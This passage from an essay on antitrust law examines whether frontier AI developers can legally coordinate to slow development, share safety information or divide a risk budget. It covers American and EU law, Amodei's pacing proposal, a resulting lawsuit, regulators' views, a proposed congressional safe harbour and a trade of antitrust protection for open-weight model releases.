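A private agreement also can't bind a company that hasn't signed it. If a fifth developer arrives, the original four have to cut their own risk or keep the newcomer out to stay within the limit. They could do the latter by persuading cloud companies not to rent it computers, but that would be a collective boycott. Some of those cloud companies also have a stake in the result, such as Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a blog post from July 2026.

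### The American rule and the engineers' defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, American courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output for its own sake, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without studying their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

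Safety doesn't obviously count as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. It added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that arguments for them should be made to Congress.

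AI developers that say competition forces them to release models too quickly are making nearly the same argument. They could reply that competition for customers can't protect most victims of an engineered pandemic, who would never have bought anything from them. That is a good argument for regulation, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, and the Court made no exception to protect them.

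The decision still leaves room for some safety rules, because the Court accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition. An agreement to publish comparable safety results would be much easier to defend than an agreement to release fewer models.

### The European exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit production, technical development or investment, and a joint pause in training could limit all three.

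In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. EU law let the carmakers cooperate on the technology, but they had agreed not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. A private risk budget could go wrong in the same way. If four developers agree to limit their risk to 0.25% each, they may also agree informally that none of them will make the others look bad by reducing its risk to 0.10%.

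Unlike American law, the treaty has a written exemption with four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999, the Commission applied this exemption to companies that made most of the washing machines sold in Europe and had agreed to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The companies still competed on price and everything else.

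AI developers that jointly withdrew their least safe models might have a similar case. Their customers would share the benefit, because an engineered pandemic would kill customers too, but the developers would need evidence for their risk estimates. Fixed shares would probably fail the last two conditions. A common safety test might achieve much of the benefit with less restriction, and an agreement that sets every frontier developer's share leaves little competition at the frontier.

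### Four agreements, from least to most exposed

| Agreement between competitors | What each company still decides alone | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | Everything it makes and sells | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Adopting a common test | What to train, when to release it and what to charge | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if the test is open and fair |
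| Pausing training together | How to sell its existing models | Possibly illegal per se | Illegal unless exempt |
| Fixing each company's share | How to use its share | Probably illegal per se | Illegal, and unlikely to be exempt |

In 2014 the American agencies announced that sharing technical details of cyberattacks, which are similar to safety information, was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that their statement concerned information such as threat signatures, not prices, output or business plans. A developer is therefore fairly safe legally if it warns its rivals about a new jailbreak, but much less safe if it reveals its release dates so that they can check its risk estimate.

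Companies are cautious even about the safer kind of cooperation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation.

A common test is riskier for newcomers because incumbents may control it. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld the resulting antitrust judgment in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). Four AI incumbents could do something similar by writing a test that only their kind of model can pass.

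Any company can pause training on its own, but legal problems arise when it pauses because its rivals have promised to pause too. A pause is also most attractive when rivals have made that promise. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Even a modest delay can raise the problem. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to let the government test new models for longer than the 30 days suggested in a recent executive order. Each fears losing customers if it waits alone, but agreeing to wait together could look like restricting output.

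Fixing shares is even worse than a pause because it divides the market as well as limiting output. It could also protect the same four companies for years, whereas a pause ends.

### What government involvement changes

If Congress set the risk budget and a federal agency divided it, companies could follow the rules without making agreements with each other. They could also lobby together for such a law, since American antitrust law generally doesn't bar competitors from jointly petitioning the government.

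Informal approval offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to raise its price pointed out that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Frontier developers that divided a risk budget at a White House meeting could also lack immunity unless a statute covered them.

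American states can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if they actively supervise the companies' conduct. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists told non-dentists to stop offering cheaper teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no immunity, because its members competed in the market and the state hadn't actively supervised their decision. So a state couldn't safely leave a committee of incumbent developers to divide an AI risk budget.

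EU law makes a similar distinction. For decades, Italian match manufacturers divided production quotas among themselves through a consortium set up by law. In a 2003 case about the consortium, the European Court of Justice held that a competition authority must disregard national laws that require companies to break the EU's competition rules. Companies aren't liable for past conduct that a law forced on them, but they are if the law merely encouraged it.

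It therefore matters who decides the total and the shares. A public authority is regulating if it chooses the total, hears from newcomers and sets the shares itself, but it may be protecting a cartel if it only approves what four incumbents have already agreed.

### Amodei's call to slow down

These questions became practical on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight summarises. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, so it needed no agreement between competitors.

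In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could attack software on its own with a certain success rate might have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer went further. Amodei suggested that companies could also limit training compute, the kinds of training they do and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination, with inspections, to other countries, including undemocratic ones.

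Amodei's checkpoints resemble a common test, while limits on training compute are close to production quotas. None of these measures caps total risk.

He recognised the legal problem and asked the government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But Sam Altman had written in September that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

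Within a week of the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence, as CBS News describes it, is that the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. That seems weak, because praising a proposal isn't promising to follow it. But the plaintiffs' legal theory, that competitors can't decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous, closely follows the engineers' case. Even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers more cautious about the next meeting with competitors.

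### What competition officials have said

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He believes they want barriers against newcomers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver.

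Ferguson's suspicion doesn't prove regulatory capture, but he is right that a fixed risk budget combined with an exemption would threaten newcomers more than either measure alone. The budget limits how many developers can enter, and the exemption could let existing developers decide how to divide the budget.

The acting head of antitrust at the Department of Justice (DOJ), Stanley Woodward, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance, which would fill the gap left when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024.

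Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, which would limit how much their guidance could reassure companies.

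Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states, as Just Security points out. After the 2014 statement on cyberattacks, Congress still had to pass a law in 2015 to settle the matter. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information, but a joint pause would need a statute to be reasonably safe from lawsuits.

### The safe harbour before Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had proposed such a statute two months before Amodei's essay. Their amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record of July 13, 2026, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information and help one another counter listed dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and theft by hostile countries. They could also coordinate to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they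 first notified the Attorney General in writing.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce those risks, which would be hard to prove for a pause that also raised profits. However, the amendment only requires companies to notify the Attorney General of their plan, not to get it approved. It also exempts the notices from disclosure, so a newcomer might never learn that its rivals had agreed on a limit that affects it.

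Another gap is that the amendment states that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit companies to divide markets or boycott anyone, but doesn't state the same for coordinated delays. Four incumbents could argue that fixed shares of a risk budget are a way of "otherwise limiting" AI. They might lose, because a court could find that they also wanted to protect their profits, but Congress could easily close the gap.

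On July 23 the sponsors and several members of the House introduced the idea as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters. According to a Just Security article whose authors helped develop the proposal, courts could stop cooperation likely to increase the listed risks, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

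The senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But no such exemption appears to have become law by December 2026, and the separate bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a stricter model. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and officials monitor the meetings. The government used this process during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. If AI developers agreed to pause training together, this process would protect newcomers better than a written notice would.

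### Trading a safe harbour for open models

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested that companies should pay for their exemption. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes a trade that would work as follows:

1. Congress creates a safe harbour in which frontier developers may cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models.
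2. A developer that uses it commits to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators assess the risk of each model before its release.
4. If the model passes, the developer publishes the weights, and other companies can adapt the model or sell access to it.

The proposal is meant to replace some of the competition that the safe harbour might remove. When many hosting companies offer the same open model, they push its price down towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute also wants American models to displace Chinese ones, which accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models. A regular release schedule would help because businesses can't plan around occasional releases.

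Under a fixed limit, though, releasing models in return for cooperation uses up some of the allowed risk. Suppose cooperation lets four developers cut their risk from 0.25% to 0.20% each, so the total falls from 1% to 0.80%. In return, each publishes one model a year, and each model adds 0.02 percentage points for as long as people can use it. The total rises to 0.88% after the first year's releases, 0.96% after the second and 1.04% after the third. Society is then over its limit and stays there, because nobody can recall the models.

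If the risk from each release halves every year instead, the releases never add more than 0.16 percentage points and the total stays below 1%, so the trade is a good one on these numbers. If a fifth developer joins, the trade becomes harder to sustain, because that developer adds its own 0.20% and another yearly release.

The Manhattan Institute accepts that a suitable open model has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives but safe enough to publish, and it believes a narrow range of such models exists. These requirements can conflict. A model that is no better than its rivals adds little risk but attracts few customers, and the improvements that would attract them may also make it more useful to attackers. A developer could perhaps meet both requirements with a model that is excellent at ordinary programming but poor at hacking, provided it stayed poor at hacking after other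 people modified it.

Independent evaluation helps only if the evaluators keep a running total of the small increases in risk from successive releases. The release schedule is a problem because it commits a developer to publish again next year even if none of the risk budget remains. Evaluators would also face pressure to approve a model if its developer would lose antitrust protection by missing a release. To stay within a fixed budget, developers could release a model only if enough of the budget remained, and those that postponed a release for this reason would have to keep their antitrust protection.

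The trade would also mostly benefit companies other than the frontier newcomers it might harm. Start-ups that build products on open models would gain, and so would their customers. A fifth frontier developer would get little from a cheap model weaker than its own, and it could still face four incumbents with legal permission to coordinate. It would benefit more if Congress opened the safe harbour to every qualified developer on equal terms, published the companies' notices and left the division of the budget to a public authority.
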